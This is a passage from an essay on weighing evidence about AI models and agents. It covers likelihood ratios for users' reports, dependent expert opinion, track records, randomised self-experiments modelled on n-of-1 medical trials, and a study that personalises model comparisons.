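| Typical tasks, up to two failures excused | 99.9% | 68% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Typical tasks, a perfect score picked from ten executives | almost 100% | 73% | 1.4 | 26% |
| Familiar tasks, every failure counted | 90% | 67% | 1.4 | 25% |
| Familiar tasks, a perfect score picked from ten executives | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 20% |

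The 98% is a guess. If the worse agent would complete only 95% of familiar tasks, the fourth ratio would be 2.5 instead of 1.4. A reader who can't decide between 98% and 95% can try both, but neither makes the claim more likely than not.

A success on a familiar task is less informative than one on a typical task, but a failure is more informative. If the executive had reported exactly one failure in 20, the ratio would be 0.61 for typical tasks and 0.33 for familiar ones.

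The same steps work for a critic's report. Suppose a lawyer says that an agent failed three of the five tasks she gave it, and we want to know whether it succeeds on 90% or 50% of typical tasks. If her tasks were typical, that result is 39 times as likely from the worse agent. But suppose she gave it only problems she had already failed to solve, and that the better agent would solve 45% of these and the worse one 30%. Three failures in five would then be about equally likely from either agent.

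### When other people agree

The executive's colleagues may all say that he is right. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers would add no evidence for the guru's opinion, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong.

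Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. The first person's report has its own ratio, and a second person's agreement multiplies it by:

P(second agrees, if the first says so and the claim is true) ÷ P(second agrees, if the first says so and the claim is false)

A second person's agreement adds evidence only if they would be less likely to agree if the first person were wrong. The strength of that evidence is the chance that they would agree if the first person were right, divided by the chance that they would agree if the first person were wrong. For a blind follower, this ratio is 1 ÷ 1. For a follower who repeats 80% of what he hears, whether or not it is true, it is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is also 1, so neither follower's agreement adds evidence.

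Suppose the executive's report has a likelihood ratio of 6.7. A colleague who only repeats it doesn't change the ratio. If she tries 20 typical tasks of her own and they all succeed, the combined ratio is 6.7 × 6.7, or about 45. If she instead checks his results for mistakes, and would endorse his claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the combined ratio is about 10. Her agreement therefore adds some evidence even when it partly depends on his results.

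The main reply to Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is *When experts disagree* (2007), in which the philosopher David Coady argues that the principle "is not in general true". Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reasoning with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat her forecasts may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If sensible people who know her record trust her, that is a reason to trust her more.

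Coady is right that a copied opinion can add weight, but only up to a limit. Suppose a reader thinks the executive is equally likely to be a careful tester, whose verdicts are right 90% of the time, or a careless one, who is right half the time. His verdict that the agent is ready then has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. A colleague who has never opened the agent, but who knows which kind of tester he is and repeats only careful people's verdicts, passes his on. The reader now knows he is careful, so the ratio rises to 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. If a hundred more colleagues pass it on for the same reason, the ratio stays at 9. Most people who repost a stranger's praise of a chatbot probably know little about how carefully the stranger tested it, so they add much less than this colleague.

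In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett defends a principle close to Goldman's, that an opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had. In his example, Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, while millions of other people judge by how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the others say it is male, the chance that it is male is only about 50%, because there have been only two tests. Similarly, thousands of people who try the same viral puzzle on a new model may learn how often it fails that puzzle, but they learn little else about the model.

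Readers often can't tell who copied whom. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish people who share evidence, share a background or have talked to each other. All three can produce the same agreement, but a reader should weigh them differently. Experiments they review suggest that people often fail to notice when sources rely on the same evidence, though they seem to allow better for shared backgrounds. Pilditch and colleagues also argue that the standard Bayesian tools, which handle a few sources well, can't represent even a small social network whose members influence one another. So nobody can calculate exactly how much weight a thousand posts on X deserve, but a rough count of the separate tests behind them is a better guide than the number of posts.

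A manager can prevent some of this copying, for example by asking five people to test an agent and write down their verdicts before any of them sees the others'. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* describes a similar case, in which a doctor giving a second opinion sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis and judges only from the symptoms and test results. She may take her colleague's view into account in her private belief, but her second opinion is more useful if she leaves that view out.

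### Track records

Goldman suggests that a layperson's best evidence about an expert may be the expert's track record. The layperson can check some of that record without already knowing the right answers, because some claims become easy to check later. For example, few people could work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know.

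AI commentators make many claims of this kind, such as that an agent will be handling a company's refunds without supervision by March. Suppose one commentator is right on 90% of such claims and another on 60%. The first is almost ten times as likely as the second to get exactly nine out of ten right, so a reader can learn a lot from even a short record. But the record has to include the predictions the commentator has stopped mentioning, as the New York Times' count of Musk's goals did.

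A good track record also supports only claims similar to the ones that proved right. Shumer was right in February 2026 that the newest models were much better, which is a reason to listen if he says the same about the next ones. His being right about that is a much weaker reason to believe him about how soon accountants will feel the effects. Goldman admits that laypeople often can't find any track record, and a juror can't leave the courtroom to look one up.

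### Tests that users can run themselves

The executive could make his report much more informative with a few hours of extra work. He would first list every job his office did last month, including those he would never think of giving to an agent, and have a computer pick 20 at random. He would also write down what counts as success for each job before the agent starts. Otherwise he may decide afterwards that a section missing from the agent's report didn't matter.

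He should then log every attempt, with the prompt, the model version and any help he gave. If the agent succeeds on the third prompt, the log should show two failures and a success. Writing only "It did the job" would be true but would leave out how much work he put in.

Unfamiliar jobs are the best evidence for telling the two agents apart. Suppose 80% of the office's work is familiar and the agents complete 99.5% and 98% of it, as before. For their overall rates to be 99% and 90%, they must complete about 97% and 58% of the unfamiliar jobs. Five successes in five unfamiliar jobs then have a likelihood ratio of 13, compared with 1.4 for 20 successes in 20 familiar ones. If a random draw includes few unfamiliar jobs, he can randomly draw more of them. He should then report the two success rates separately, because a combined figure would give the unfamiliar jobs too much weight.

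An expert comparing two models, or an agent with a human, can ask a colleague to remove the names and shuffle the results, then choose the better result in each pair before learning which is which. If he had no real preference, the chance of his choosing the same one at least nine times in ten would be about 2%. Blinding won't work if he recognises a model's style. To check for this, he can write down his guesses about which is which and see how often he was right.

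Even a complete log gives only a rough idea of how much time AI saves. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 logged Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and these estimates were compared with the time people actually spent. The estimated time without AI ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the actual time. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit, and the researcher who did the analysis believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. To measure that gain, a user has to do some of the work without AI.

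### Trials with one participant

Doctors have the same problem when they want to know whether a drug helps a particular patient. They often just prescribe it and see what happens. *Me's me and you's you*, a study of patients' views, lists things that can mislead them, including natural recovery, the placebo effect, and the wish of doctor and patient not to disappoint each other.

An n-of-1 trial is a randomised trial in which a single patient alternates between treatments in a random order. Ideally the patient has at least three periods on each treatment, and neither patient nor doctor knows which one is in use. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* traces the first description in clinical medicine to 1986, when Gordon Guyatt and colleagues reported on a patient with severe asthma. The idea is older than the name, though. *Understanding Variation in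 Sets of N-of-1 Trials* describes how the researchers Cushny and Peebles gave inmates of the "Insane Asylum at Kalamazoo" three possible sleeping drugs on different nights, with drug-free nights in between.

According to *Exploring the Potential for Collaborative Use of an App-Based Platform*, the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine gives these trials its top rating, level 1, as evidence of whether a treatment benefits a patient. One person's experience can therefore be excellent evidence about that person if chance decides when the treatment starts and stops, though it is still weak evidence about anyone else.

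The programmer Mike Judge ran a very similar test on himself in 2025. *AI and Software Productivity* (Kling) quotes his description. For each task, he estimated how long it would take by hand, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded when he started and finished. After six weeks he couldn't tell whether AI made him faster or slower, and he calculated that he would need another four months of data to find out. *Where's the Shovelware?* (jmason, 2025) quotes Judge as saying he was a median of 21% slower with AI. That difference could have been chance, but he was sure AI wasn't doubling his speed.

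A programmer could plausibly rule out that AI doubles his speed while remaining unsure about smaller effects, because large effects take far fewer tasks to detect. Suppose about two-thirds of his tasks take between half and twice as long as he estimates. By the usual statistical standards, he would need about 32 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in speed, but about 300 for the same chance of detecting a 20% saving in time.

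Medical guidance suggests two improvements to Judge's design. *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* recommends randomising in small blocks, so that each pair of periods includes both treatments. A programmer who gives up halfway then still has a balanced comparison, which coin flips don't guarantee. The guidance also suggests having the results assessed blind when the treatment can't be hidden. For example, a colleague can review the programmer's code without knowing whether he used AI.

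When tasks are assigned in pairs, the programmer can predict the second assignment from the first, so he should fix the order of his tasks before he starts. He should also include the tasks he would hate to do without AI. Developers in METR's second trial withheld such tasks.

N-of-1 trials work best for treatments that start and stop acting quickly. AI help only partly meets this condition. It stops when the programmer closes the tool, but he may be slower on the next task, which he does without AI, because he has to work with AI-written code he doesn't understand. That delay would be counted against working by hand.

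These trials also take effort, and few doctors run them. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* attributes this to complicated designs, statistical difficulties and clinicians' limited awareness of the method. The scoping review also reports little evidence that patients do better with them than with usual care. For a $20 subscription, a user may reasonably decide that a rough impression is good enough. A company about to buy 5,000 subscriptions has a much better reason to ask some of its staff to run randomized trials of the product first.

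### Making vibe-tests systematic

Most people who test AI do something much less formal. In the April 2026 study of vibe-testing by Itzhak and colleagues, described earlier, 82% of the 51 volunteers said they had done it. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing models' answers side by side. Asked how they judged the answers, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with the way they work.

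The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and YouTube. They concluded that people personalise both what they ask and how they judge the answer. Someone testing a recipe assistant, for instance, chooses how much to say about her kitchen, then decides whether a short answer is better than a thorough one. Itzhak and colleagues turned this into a three-step procedure. A language model converts a short description of a user into a profile, rewrites benchmark questions as that user might ask them, and compares two models' answers by that user's priorities. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, it wins automatically.

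They tried this with four invented users. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on a sample of 100 short programming problems.

| Invented user | Original question | Personalised question | Reworded, but not personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |

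The first column of results may be the most useful to someone reading reviews. The original questions were the same for every user, so only the judging differed, yet GPT-5.1's share of wins ranged from 1% to 91%. GPT-5.1 tended to give short, direct answers, while the smaller model explained more, like a tutor. Two honest reviewers could read the same pair of answers and recommend different models, so a review is more useful if it says what the reviewer was looking for.

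Personalised questions narrowed the range to between 43% and 77%, presumably because GPT-5.1 could then tailor its answers to the user. The effect varied between models. For the beginner, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B beat a smaller model from the same family 54% of the time with or without personalisation.

It is unclear whether real users would agree with these verdicts. Six graduate students checked some of them and agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original questions. But only eight of the 32 comparisons they checked used personalised questions, and agreement on those was too low to be conclusive. GPT-5.1 wrote many of the personalised questions and was one of the three judges of its own answers, although the results were mostly similar when another model wrote the questions. Personalising the questions also made them longer and more detailed, so the researchers can't be sure which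 change mattered.

The experiment covered only short programming problems with a single reply, but people often vibe-test a model over a long conversation about something with no clear right answer. Each model also answered each question only once, so although the procedure can help a user choose between two models, it can't measure how consistent either one is.
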